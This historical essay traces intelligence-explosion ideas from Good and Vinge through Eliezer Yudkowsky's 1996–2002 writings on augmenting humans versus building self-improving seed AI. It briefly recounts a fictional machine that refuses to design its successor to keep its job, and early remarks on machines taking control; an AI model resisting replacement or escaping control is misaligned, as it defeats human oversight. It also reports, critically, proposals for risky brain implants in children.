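# Human intelligence augmentation and the intelligence explosion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, 1996 to 2026

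## The idea of an intelligence explosion before 1996

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent systems, until they far exceed human ability. The systems may be computers, but they could also be people, since anyone who found a way to raise human intelligence could use the gain to look for better ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979), an American writer on artificial intelligence, has argued about both possibilities since 1996, and has changed his mind about which will come first and which deserves support. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier given the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described several ways to reach an intelligence explosion, including some that raise human intelligence, in *The Coming Technological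 Singularity* (1993).

### Good's argument

Parts of the argument predate the 1965 paper, and Muehlhauser (2012) collected them in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described machines that build other machines. He held that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler ones, but that above this level the process can become explosive, with each machine building one that has more potential than itself. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Good used the word "explosion" in a 1959 lecture, where he also warned that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

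The 1965 version takes up only a few sentences. Step by step, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person, its own makers included.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself, which is a better designer again, and so on.
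5. Human intelligence ends up far behind.

By definition, such a machine would out-design any human engineer, but it doesn't follow that it could improve on itself or that the improvements would continue. Suppose the first machine beats its makers by 10 points on some scale of design ability, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each gain is *r* times the last, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1, and has no ceiling when *r* is 1 or more. Any ceiling could still be far above human ability. Good assumed that the gains would be large enough. Nearly fifty years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a gain in intelligence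 yields when it is used to improve intelligence again.

Good answered one objection at some length. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth its cost, but thought that for twice the cost it could probably be made ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two. His reply depends on the assumption that machine ability has no natural limit at the human level, so engineers who reach that level will soon pass it.

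Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought the refusal would not stop the process, since the machine could gradually improve itself by adding new equipment. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. They also use "superintelligence" instead of Good's "ultraintelligence" for a mind much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

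Good famously concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of Good often omit this condition. The one in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a beginner's guide from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, stops just before it. Good wanted the machine built early and thought human survival depended on it. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which another author had estimated at no less than £100 billion. But he added that it was uncertain whether this value was positive or negative, because the machines might make the human race redundant.

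He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, and he was wrong. He guessed better about the construction. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement and handles ordinary language well, which is a fair rough description of the leading AI systems of 2026. (He also expected the artificial neurons to talk to each other by tiny radio transmitters.)

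Until such a machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working very closely together. The computer would supply speed and accuracy, and the person would supply imagination. He saw this as an interim stage, useful partly because its successes would attract money for bigger machines.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge gave the human side a much larger part. In an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

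- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological methods of improving the human intellect itself.

Every route except the biological one depends on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and he wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast was weak because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. By his account, some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, and most expected parity in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than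 generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion and greater-than-human intelligence might never arrive.

Vinge also saw no reason why the new minds should not create still more intelligent ones, and on a shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tries out changes on living animals, whereas humans can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. He called the resulting break in history the Singularity, a point past which the old models of the world no longer apply. The word later gained so many other meanings that Yudkowsky, who had once used it for his own subject, told readers to forget it.

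Takeoff is the usual term for the rise from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang, lasts hours to months, and a soft takeoff is slower. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, uses "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. Distinguishing them is more useful, because a feedback process can also run slowly, and one that works through human beings almost certainly would.

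Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that speed alone accounts for much of what superintelligence would mean. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind, and he admitted it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

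### The case for amplifying humans

Vinge observed that people who talked about creating superhuman minds were usually thinking of an AI project. He called the alternative intelligence amplification and urged researchers to take it just as seriously, though not at the expense of AI. One reason he gave was that it was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing, since every improvement in finding or sharing information adds something to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

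He also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was much easier than building AI, because it starts from a mind that works, whereas an AI researcher has to find out what a mind is and then build one. He drew precedents from biology, citing Lynn Margulis's case that mutually beneficial partnerships between organisms drive evolution, and A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals.

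The argument is plausible for tools, which leave the brain alone, but much weaker for anything implanted in it. In Vinge's account, a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and surgeons might not need to place it precisely, because people can learn to use a crude connection. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and position an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding a channel with that capacity to the brain's existing paths looked harder still. Vinge suggested placing the electrodes while the brain is forming, beginning with animal embryos. Building a really good interface therefore requires understanding the brain in detail, which is much of the work that the human route was supposed to avoid.

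Most of Vinge's proposed projects were more modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, better software for group work, and computers that people could use away from a desk. He thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Apart from the embryo experiments, he gave biology only one line in the list, and he did not mention drugs or genes.

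Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he ended up unsure. One of his readers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved as rivals over millions of years, and Vinge thought that a being designed from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced human. He saw no way to refuse both paths, because he thought each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

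### Three kinds of augmentation

Good wrote about machines, but his reasoning applies to any mind that can improve minds. In a five-minute talk from 2007, Yudkowsky explained the intelligence explosion with a human example. If engineers invent brain–computer interfaces that make people substantially smarter, those people will probably design the next generation of interfaces, whose users will do a better job on the generation after that. He called an AI that rewrites its own source code the "purest case" of the same process.

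Intelligence augmentation, the more common name for what Vinge called amplification, means raising human thinking ability by any method. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg distinguished improvements to internal systems from those to external ones, and judged that computing had so far produced the most dramatic gains. The internal methods are worth dividing again by how soon their gains can go back into research, because that timing matters for the feedback loop.

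*Tools outside the head* include writing, computers and networks. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had been working on such tools as aids to thought long before Vinge's essay. A better tool can reach millions of users quickly, and anyone who dislikes it can stop using it, but it leaves the user's brain unchanged.

*Changes to a living brain* come from drugs, surgery or implants. If they worked, an adult researcher could benefit within months, but they could also damage existing abilities. A brain–computer interface of the kind Vinge imagined is partly a tool, but it belongs here if it requires electrodes in the brain.

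*Changes to the genes of future people* are made before there is a brain to damage. Parents using in vitro fertilization might choose among embryos, or doctors might one day edit an embryo's DNA. The child would need twenty years or more to become a scientist, so each round of improvement would take about a human generation.

Estimates of how much any of these methods could achieve are usually given in IQ points. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 points. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 above 130, and about one in 740 above 145.

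### Yudkowsky and the Sequences

Yudkowsky published his first essays on the subject in 1996, as a teenager, and in 2000 co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". This includes his essays from the years when he first favored enhanced humans and then turned to AI, so they are evidence of how his thinking developed, not of what he believes now.

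Yudkowsky's best-known writings are the Sequences, a long series of essays from 2006 to 2009. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* page, the blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, and moved his old posts there as its first content. The Sequences are named for the linked series into which he grouped posts to be read in order, although only about half of the essays belonged to such a series, according to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* page. The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* contains an edited selection of the essays.

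Most of the Sequences are about other things, such as evidence, self-deception, the meaning of words, quantum mechanics and ethics. The discussion of self-improving minds comes mostly from late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly. They later collected the exchange as a book. "Growing Up is Hard", the essay that deals most directly with upgrading a human brain, is part of a series about what a good future would be like to live in.

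## 1996: the first case for enhancing human brains

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told the Extropians mailing list about two web pages he had written. The list's members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In his announcement, *Sites* (1996), he described "Staring into the Singularity" as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other page, "Algernon's Law", was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with then-current technology.

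Yudkowsky took the goal of a Singularity from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading Vinge's remark that the world would pass beyond human understanding, immediately agreeing with it, and knowing how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Algernon's Law* (1996, revised February 1999), he wrote of "neurohackers", people who improve minds with surgery and drugs, and of a Singularity "dependent upon them".

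### What it means to be smarter

Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. This definition opens "Staring into the Singularity", and he quoted it in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), a reply to a skeptic on the list. The definition assumes that a mind thinks by combining basic units, which he called semantic primitives, into larger structures. Visual images and causal links are examples. A smarter mind has better units, or better ways of combining them, so it sees at a glance what others have to work out.

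He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the one between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Similarly, many people can follow a proof that they would never have found.

Yudkowsky described the next step up from human intelligence as a mind whose basic units are whole structures of human thought. Such a mind could take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. He thought it would be fairly easy to engineer with a great deal of computing power, but admitted that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds.

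The skeptic was Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996). Like Vinge, Sullivan thought that no amount of extra time would let a dog think like a human, but he objected that a human with enough time could simulate any computer, however intelligent. He concluded that people could understand what a superintelligence invented, even if they could not have invented it themselves. Yudkowsky had already granted that such a simulation was possible, but thought it would take billions of years of labor. They agreed on most of the facts but differed over whether something that takes so much labor counts as understanding. Sullivan's stronger objection was that intelligence might level off at some universal point, which nothing in Yudkowsky's definition rules out.

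Another member of the list complained that Yudkowsky had offered a "measure" of smartness but no way to measure anything. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that the SAT, the American college admissions test, measures the ability to trace single causal links, but said he did not know why. He later relied heavily on his own SAT scores.

Hurrying toward the Singularity makes sense only if the new minds will treat people well, and Yudkowsky argued that they would. He expected a mind far above the human level to question all its goals and look for one that justifies itself. If human lives have objective meaning, such a mind would know it. If they have none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not mind people ending up as spare atoms. Sullivan replied "I care", and pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming an answer he did not have. By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of the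 page wrong. He was no longer sure that people would survive, even though he still felt sure that the new minds would be ethical.

### The speed argument

Human researchers had been doubling computing speed about every two years. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once the researchers were AIs running on the computers they were improving. The blogger Laurel Papworth copied his answer in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), possibly from a later revision of the page.

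Suppose that each doubling takes two years of work. Two years after AIs reach the human level, their speed doubles. They can now do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

After ten doublings the AIs run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and all the remaining doublings take about a day and a half. After twenty, the rest take about two minutes. No physical computer can keep doubling in speed forever, so the series has to stop somewhere, though possibly far above the human level. In Papworth's copy, Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021. If human-level AI had arrived with the hardware, the series would have ended in 2025. He added that he would like to do it sooner.

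The argument assumes that progress depends only on the researchers' subjective time, the time they experience. But chip research also needs factories and experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Suppose researchers are thinking for 21 of the original 24 months and waiting for a factory for the other three. Each doubling in speed halves the thinking time but leaves the waiting time unchanged. Ten doublings then take about six years instead of four, and each later one takes a little over three months. Speed still grows roughly sixteenfold per year at that point, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

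Yudkowsky also assumed that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each one needs twice as much as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and each doubling still takes two years. The philosopher David Chalmers later used the speed argument.

None of this helps a human scientist directly, since faster chips do not make neurons faster. Yudkowsky made a related point years later in the Sequences post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had the computers of 2018 ahead of time, chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. As far as he knew, computer speed was not what held the engineers back. In 1996, he therefore looked inside the brain for another way for humans to speed things up.

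### The argument of "Algernon's Law"

The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgeons greatly raise the intelligence of a mouse, Algernon, and then of a man, Charlie Gordon, but the gains do not last. Yudkowsky thought Charlie should have predicted this. John K. Clark's *Algernon's Law ?* (1996) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a simple surgical method with no downside would already have occurred as a natural mutation. A longer version, quoted in *If only you had been around to solve the problem*, connects this to Yudkowsky's definition of smartness. The explanation takes two sentences and needs no expertise, and he thought a truly brilliant Charlie would have found it before the mouse fell ill.

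Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. The human brain grew in size and function recently, by evolutionary standards. Most of its mechanisms are new, so few of them should depend on one another so heavily that further change is difficult.
2. Even so, the major useful mutations seem to have happened already. The brain sits at a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, although a very different design might be better.
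3. If a simple change could greatly raise intelligence at no net cost to survival and reproduction, it would have turned up as a mutation and spread.
4. No such change has spread. So any simple change with a large benefit must have a cost that outweighed the benefit while humans were evolving.

Yudkowsky's law is that "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law allows for enhancements that are small or complicated, and "disadvantage" here means fewer descendants, not less happiness or fewer scientific discoveries. He meant it as a working rule for engineers, like Murphy's Law, and wrote that it "can't be outwitted by accident". In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996) he called it "not absolute". He was mainly arguing against the hope that someone could create a superhuman by putting an electrode into a brain.

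The first two premises are in tension. If the brain changed so recently, natural selection may not have had time to optimize it fully. Hal Finney made this objection in a post to the same list (2002). A million years is about 50,000 human generations, and bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years. Some straightforward improvements could easily remain untried.

Other readers pointed to gains that evolution cannot reach even with plenty of time. In the thread *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), Dan Hook gave the example of the nautilus, whose eye would work better with a lens but lacks one, presumably because of how the animal develops. Clark granted that a single small mutation was very unlikely to raise intelligence dramatically without a drawback, but thought the argument failed for a pair of mutations. If the first is harmful by itself, it disappears before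 the second can occur. He compared this to changing a tire, which requires taking the old one off first and so leaves the car with three wheels, a stage that natural selection cannot favor.

These objections narrow the law without refuting it, and Yudkowsky accepted the narrower version. In *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002), he restated it as a filter. It applies to a proposed enhancement that could easily have occurred as a single mutation, or by an obvious series of small steps, at any time over a long period. Anything that passes the filter is worth a closer look. Bostrom and Sandberg later built a more careful evolutionary test on similar reasoning.

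### Where the cost might lie

Yudkowsky gave his fullest defense of the law in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), which he contributed to the same thread as Hook. (Nootropics are drugs meant to improve thinking.) He saw three ways in which greater intelligence could be an evolutionary disadvantage. Geniuses might provoke a mob, or lose interest in having children. He thought little of this explanation, which was popular with science-fiction writers. A larger or faster brain might also run into a biological limit, such as the width of the birth canal or the supply of energy, but medicine could get around such limits.

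Yudkowsky put most weight on trade-offs between mental abilities, which he illustrated with search trees. A search tree represents a problem as a series of choices. Its breadth is the number of options at each choice, and its depth is the number of successive choices. The size of the tree is roughly the breadth raised to the power of the depth, so a tree with two options and ten levels has about 1,000 positions. Yudkowsky allotted one neuron to each position. Doubling the number of neurons to about 2,000 would add only an eleventh level, a 10% increase in depth.

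Suppose two abilities have about a million neurons each. Ability A searches ten levels deep with four options at each level, and ability B searches five levels deep with sixteen. If A takes over all of B's neurons, A gains half a level of depth and B is lost. On these numbers, a brain that favors one ability at the expense of another loses far more than it gains, and natural selection would remove it.

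The example is simplified, and half a level of extra depth could matter more in some tasks than the percentage suggests. But it supports a broader conclusion than Yudkowsky needed. If thinking is mostly search of this kind, doubling the hardware of any mind, whether an AI or a brain, makes it only slightly better. Returns on cognitive reinvestment would then be low, though he did not draw that conclusion in the post.

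### Ways round the law

Yudkowsky's 1996 page listed three ways around the law. People can accept a loss in some abilities for a large gain in another. They can design a package of changes that are each harmful alone but beneficial together, which evolution would need eons to assemble. They can also choose changes that would have reduced their ancestors' fertility, because they care about many things besides leaving descendants.

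In the 1997 post he added more concrete ideas. Transplanted fetal tissue might provide extra neurons, or a drug might make existing neurons carry signals faster. Another drug might return an adult brain to a childlike state, making it temporarily less intelligent but much faster at learning. He also liked the idea of delaying puberty until age 22. These were guesses, and he offered no evidence that they would work. Finney's example of a way around the law was more practical because it relied on existing medicine. Larger heads once made live birth less likely, but surgeons can now deliver such babies by Caesarean section.

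Designing a package of changes would be the most powerful method, but it would require knowing what each change does and how the changes interact. In 1996 nobody understood the brain well enough for that, so Yudkowsky built his practical program on the other two options.

### Specialization

Yudkowsky used "specialization" to mean strengthening one mental ability by diverting brain resources to it from others. He pictured the mind as a set of modules, each a group of neurons that handles one kind of processing, such as analyzing causes or combining small parts into a design. Neurons cannot switch jobs quickly, but he believed that a constantly active module attracts more of them, especially in childhood. A module kept active for years should therefore grow at the expense of its neighbors.

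Nobody knew where the modules for reasoning were, so Yudkowsky proposed reaching them through the emotions, which he thought were in older parts of the brain and easier to locate. His "Key Hypothesis" was that particular emotions evolved to activate particular abilities. Despair, for instance, would trigger an analysis of what went wrong, and frustration would trigger a search for a new design. Long-term stimulation of the right emotional center would then strengthen the matching ability. He called these pairings tentative and supported them mainly with stories about why evolution might have produced them.

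The resulting person would have serious weaknesses. In the 1997 post, Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would give up the ability to understand *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and self-reference, to become the world's greatest designer of program architectures. He then asked whether they would do it if reaching the Singularity required someone with that level of ability. He judged the trade by its effect on humanity as a whole, because one person with unprecedented ability in one area would widen the range of problems that people could solve together. This would be a one-time gain, which is weaker than a feedback loop. Specialists might design better software, but he did not explain how they would produce better Specialists.

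Yudkowsky proposed research to match emotions with abilities, then a year of tests on chimpanzees, then brain implants in children. He wanted informed consent from the children themselves, "and not from their parents, either". But he wrote that there was basically no way to predict the side effects, so no one could have told the children what they were consenting to. He believed that Specialists become capable of adult reasoning early, but the children would have had to consent before the operation made them Specialists. He told readers who wanted to try any of this to call him before they started. He also described an expensive but "entirely legal" alternative, which was to search for people whose brains were naturally specialized.

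Yudkowsky wrote that he was "very consciously" taking a cowboy attitude to counter the idea that the mind is an untouchable shrine. This explains the tone, but it doesn't make the proposal any more defensible.

### Re-engineering emotions

Yudkowsky also wanted to change emotions for their own sake, and here he meant to start with adults. He saw no physical reason why people should run out of mental energy. He thought they get bored and burn out because this stops them from spending effort on projects that do nothing for their genes, so someone who did not care about leaving descendants could do without these limits. Drawing on David Pearce, a writer who advocated using technology to abolish suffering, he considered antidepressants and direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers as sources of drive. He knew that such stimulation was dangerous, because rats that can trigger it by pressing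 a lever will do so until they starve.

Frustration was harder to remove, because he thought it was useful. He retold a story, made famous by Hofstadter, about the Sphex wasp, which inspects its burrow before dragging in a paralyzed cricket. When an experimenter moved the cricket during each inspection, the wasp repeated the routine forty times. A human would get frustrated and try something else. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to keep the signal that makes the thinking parts of the brain change their approach, and block only the signal that drains motivation. This would require a complete wiring diagram of the emotions, and he conceded that it was much harder than Specialization.

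Yudkowsky had the highest hopes for a device that would switch off rationalization, the habit of inventing reasons for what one already wants to believe. He thought even an indicator light showing when it was happening would be the greatest advance in the search for truth since the invention of science. He expected the switch to be cheap and reversible, and to add as much to intelligence as everything else on the page combined. His only evidence that the brain has a separate module for rationalization was that, he said, it had a distinct "feel" in his own mind.

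Ten years later, in the Sequences, he tried to get a similar result through written advice alone. He had been dismissive of that approach in "Algernon's Law", writing that people had worked on better ways of thinking for two and a half thousand years and had little to show for it apart from science and Socrates.

### The evidence

Yudkowsky's main example was himself. He believed that he was a natural Specialist whose brain had constantly signaled frustration or despair since birth. He called this condition "Countersphexist", after the Sphex wasp. He thought it explained why he was good at analyzing causes and designing software but bad at everyday planning, and why he had very little energy.

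He tried to show that ordinary variation was an unlikely explanation. At eleven he had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT in a talent search, second among about 8,000 seventh graders. The organizers' report placed him at the 99.9998th percentile, or one child in 500,000. But he had skipped a grade, so the report compared him with the wrong children. He realized this after writing the first version of the page and called the statistics "totally worthless".

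He still used the scores. His new estimate placed him between four and six standard deviations above the average, and he settled on odds of at least one in five million. On a normal curve, four standard deviations is about one in 32,000 and six is about one in a billion. The data therefore hardly narrow down the answer, and at the lower end his score needs no special explanation. Even odds of one in five million would be weak evidence for one, since by his own count more than a thousand people then alive would reach that level through ordinary variation.

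To close the gap, he added a second unusual fact. When he was about twelve, his mental energy "fell to zero" and he stopped going to school. He argued that two such improbable things must have a common cause, the simplest being a disturbance in one part of the brain. But a loss of energy in early adolescence is not rare, and he had no figure for how rare his kind of loss was. His remaining evidence was that his strengths and weaknesses matched the theory in detail, but he admitted that he had described them in the theory's terms only after inventing it.

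The other cases on the page are weaker still. For dyslexia he relied on an enthusiastic email about a commercial reading program, and remarked that "a few bogosity detectors go off". For manic depression he had a newspaper article about business executives. His best example was hyperlexia, in which children read words very early but have trouble understanding speech. It shows that a striking ability and a striking weakness can occur together, but not that the ability took neurons away from anything or that a surgeon could produce the same result on purpose.

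In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky still wrote that human intelligence "can be very easily enhanced" by giving a module more neurons. He expected a brain to make good use of at least double the usual number, with faster thinking, a wider search and a finer grasp of concepts. He cited "personally witnessed evidence" but conceded that the claim would be hard to prove without further experiments. A year earlier, he had used search trees to estimate that doubling the neurons would yield a gain of 10% or less.

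## 1998 to 2002: the turn from enhanced humans to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky stopped expecting enhanced humans to bring about the Singularity while he still thought they would be easy to make. Finney had pointed out on the Extropians list that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from people joining into a group mind, not from AI. On 12 September 1998 Yudkowsky replied that enhancement was great for stories, but that he expected AI to bring about the Singularity in real life.

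He called enhancement a "two-stage cycle". People build a technology that makes people smarter, and the smarter people then have to build the next technology. An AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. His own surgical methods also required years of lead time, and to be truly effective they had to begin in infancy. A few Specialists might help to write the last lines of the AI's code, he thought, "but we will not actually be the Singularity". (He wrote "we" because he counted himself as a Specialist.)

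The delay between rounds of improvement is a better argument for AI than the number of stages. Surgery in infancy is as slow as genetic change because each round takes a human generation, however clever the children are. An enhancement that worked on adults would have a much shorter cycle, and an AI would lose some of its lead if each redesign took months of testing.

### Seed AI

Five days earlier, in *SITE* (1998), Yudkowsky had announced a long, half-finished web page called "Coding a Transhuman AI", about how to design an AI that enhances itself. He called such a system a seed AI, a term he said he had invented. In 1999 he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. It would start below the human level and become more intelligent by redesigning itself.

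Yudkowsky wrote "Singularity Analysis" in reply to the futurist Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would quickly become vastly superhuman. The page gives a rough model of three quantities: the AI's intelligence, the efficiency of its code and the power of its hardware. Hardware stays the same in the short run, but a more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. If the gains shrink quickly, the process stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain produces another at least as large, the AI has passed the "Transcend Point" and keeps improving. Good's argument needs the same condition, with *r* at 1 or more.

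Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the system. An AI that can only tune its existing parts will run out of improvements, but one that understands its design can invent new parts. He guessed that a seed AI would reach this bottleneck while still below the human level, overcome it, and then pass the human range quickly.

Yudkowsky also gave a good argument for More's side. All humans think at roughly the same level, and Algernon's Law implies that evolution got stuck there, so AIs might get stuck there too. He answered that a genetically controlled process wires the human brain, and that this process doesn't get smarter when the person does. The human plateau is therefore evidence about that process, not about a mind that redesigns itself.

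This removes one reason to expect a stall, but it is no reason to think that each gain will produce another of equal size. Yudkowsky conceded repeatedly that More could be right, and thought that an AI might stay at the human level for up to ten years. Another list member asked Yudkowsky what his growth estimates were based on. He replied that nature contains no self-enhancing minds to compare with, and that he was reasoning from his own design. Nobody could check this reasoning, because the design had not been built.

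In "Singularity Analysis" he also wondered whether he could reach superintelligence if he suddenly gained the power to reprogram his neurons. He didn't know, but thought he would accidentally cripple himself first.

### The deadline

Speed mattered to Yudkowsky because he thought the world had little time left. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He meant the kind described in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. He expected its arrival to lead rapidly to nuclear war, or to war with nanotechnological weapons. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make their use unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He admitted that he found the course of events hard to picture.

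To compare technologies, he gave each a "current rate, no Singularity" (CRNS) date, the year it would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list had arrived. The dates measure how far off each technology is now, so that a planner can see which ones might overtake others. They do not form a forecast. His date for uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, assumes that nobody has nanotechnology to help.

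The argument depends on three of these dates, all of them guesses: nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. In July 1999 Yudkowsky still expected nanotechnology in 2015, but he moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. That September he explained that 2020 was when he thought researchers would build AI if he was not running things.

On these dates the weapons arrive ten years before AI and thirty years before uploading, so one of the two would have to be sped up by that much for a superintelligence to prevent the war. AI was also easier to speed up, because money could quickly buy what it mainly needed, programmers and computers. Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would start the project, provided that $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years. He planned to attract volunteers by making the code public, and companies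 by first offering AI as a tool for writing and debugging software. His target was 2010, but he preferred 2005.

Yudkowsky favored AI over uploading because he expected AI to come first. In August 1999 he wrote that if uploading had come before AI in his projection, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and would have treated AI as a toy.

This followed from Yudkowsky's rule of comparing actions by how much they shift the probabilities of good and bad futures. In an example from the *Plan*, one action leaves a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another leaves a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of a Singularity. The second action is better if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good, with both measured against the remaining possible futures. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic in practice, because rough estimates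 were enough.

### Accepting a coin flip

A list member who posted as den Otter thought this approach suicidally reckless. Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload themselves at the same time, so that nobody would be at the mercy of a machine or of whoever uploaded first. Yudkowsky replied that any given person had at most a 1% chance of being among the first to upload. He argued that AI offered ten times better odds, because even an extreme pessimist would give it a 10% chance of being benevolent. Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that kills its user 90% of the time.

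Yudkowsky's own estimate was 50%, and he wrote that one might as well flip a coin. He could accept those odds partly because he did not treat human survival as the goal. He said it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, since the first superintelligences would know what was right better than he did.

Whether those odds were acceptable also depended on the alternative. If a war that could end all life is ten years away, an even chance of a benevolent AI may be the best option. If the war is not that close, there is no reason to hurry, and delaying the AI to make it safer is far less risky. The weapons did not arrive by 2010 or in the years since. Yudkowsky thought it was cautious to plan around the early date, because a planner could not count on having until 2020. But acting on that date meant hastening a technology that he thought was as likely to be hostile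 or indifferent as benevolent.

### Why not enhance people first?

The three dates rule out uploading but not changes to living brains. On the same list, Yudkowsky put the first adults re-engineered for better reasoning ahead of AI. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)* (1999), he called enhancement probably the easiest Singularity project in strictly technical terms, because the brain is resilient, the parts already exist, and he considered himself a working sample. He thought it would cost only a few million dollars if the organizers were willing to "take casualties".

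The law stopped Yudkowsky from going ahead with the project. He wrote that it would be so illegal that the Supreme Court would burst into flames, and that running it secretly or in a poor country would add considerably to the cost. He still offered brain scans, genes and permission to clone him to anyone who tried, even Saddam Hussein, because he thought developing the technology mattered more than who had it. A few days earlier, he had written that searching for people with naturally unusual brains was more cost-effective, given the law and the years children take to grow up.

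Yudkowsky also doubted that enhanced people would be safer than AI. He told den Otter that human minds are "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes", and that the risk of destructive insanity would be far higher than in a clean artificial design. He would sooner trust an AI than an upgraded version of himself. He argued that the human route had so many preconditions that its outcome would need to be hugely better to justify the lower chance of reaching it.

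Yudkowsky gave this warning and called the brain resilient eight days apart. The two statements are compatible if they apply to changes of different sizes. A Specialist has the ordinary human design with more neurons in one place, whereas a human who becomes a superintelligence needs a new design. An enhanced human who only helps to write an AI needs just the smaller change, and in 1999 Yudkowsky still described enhancement as a means to AI.

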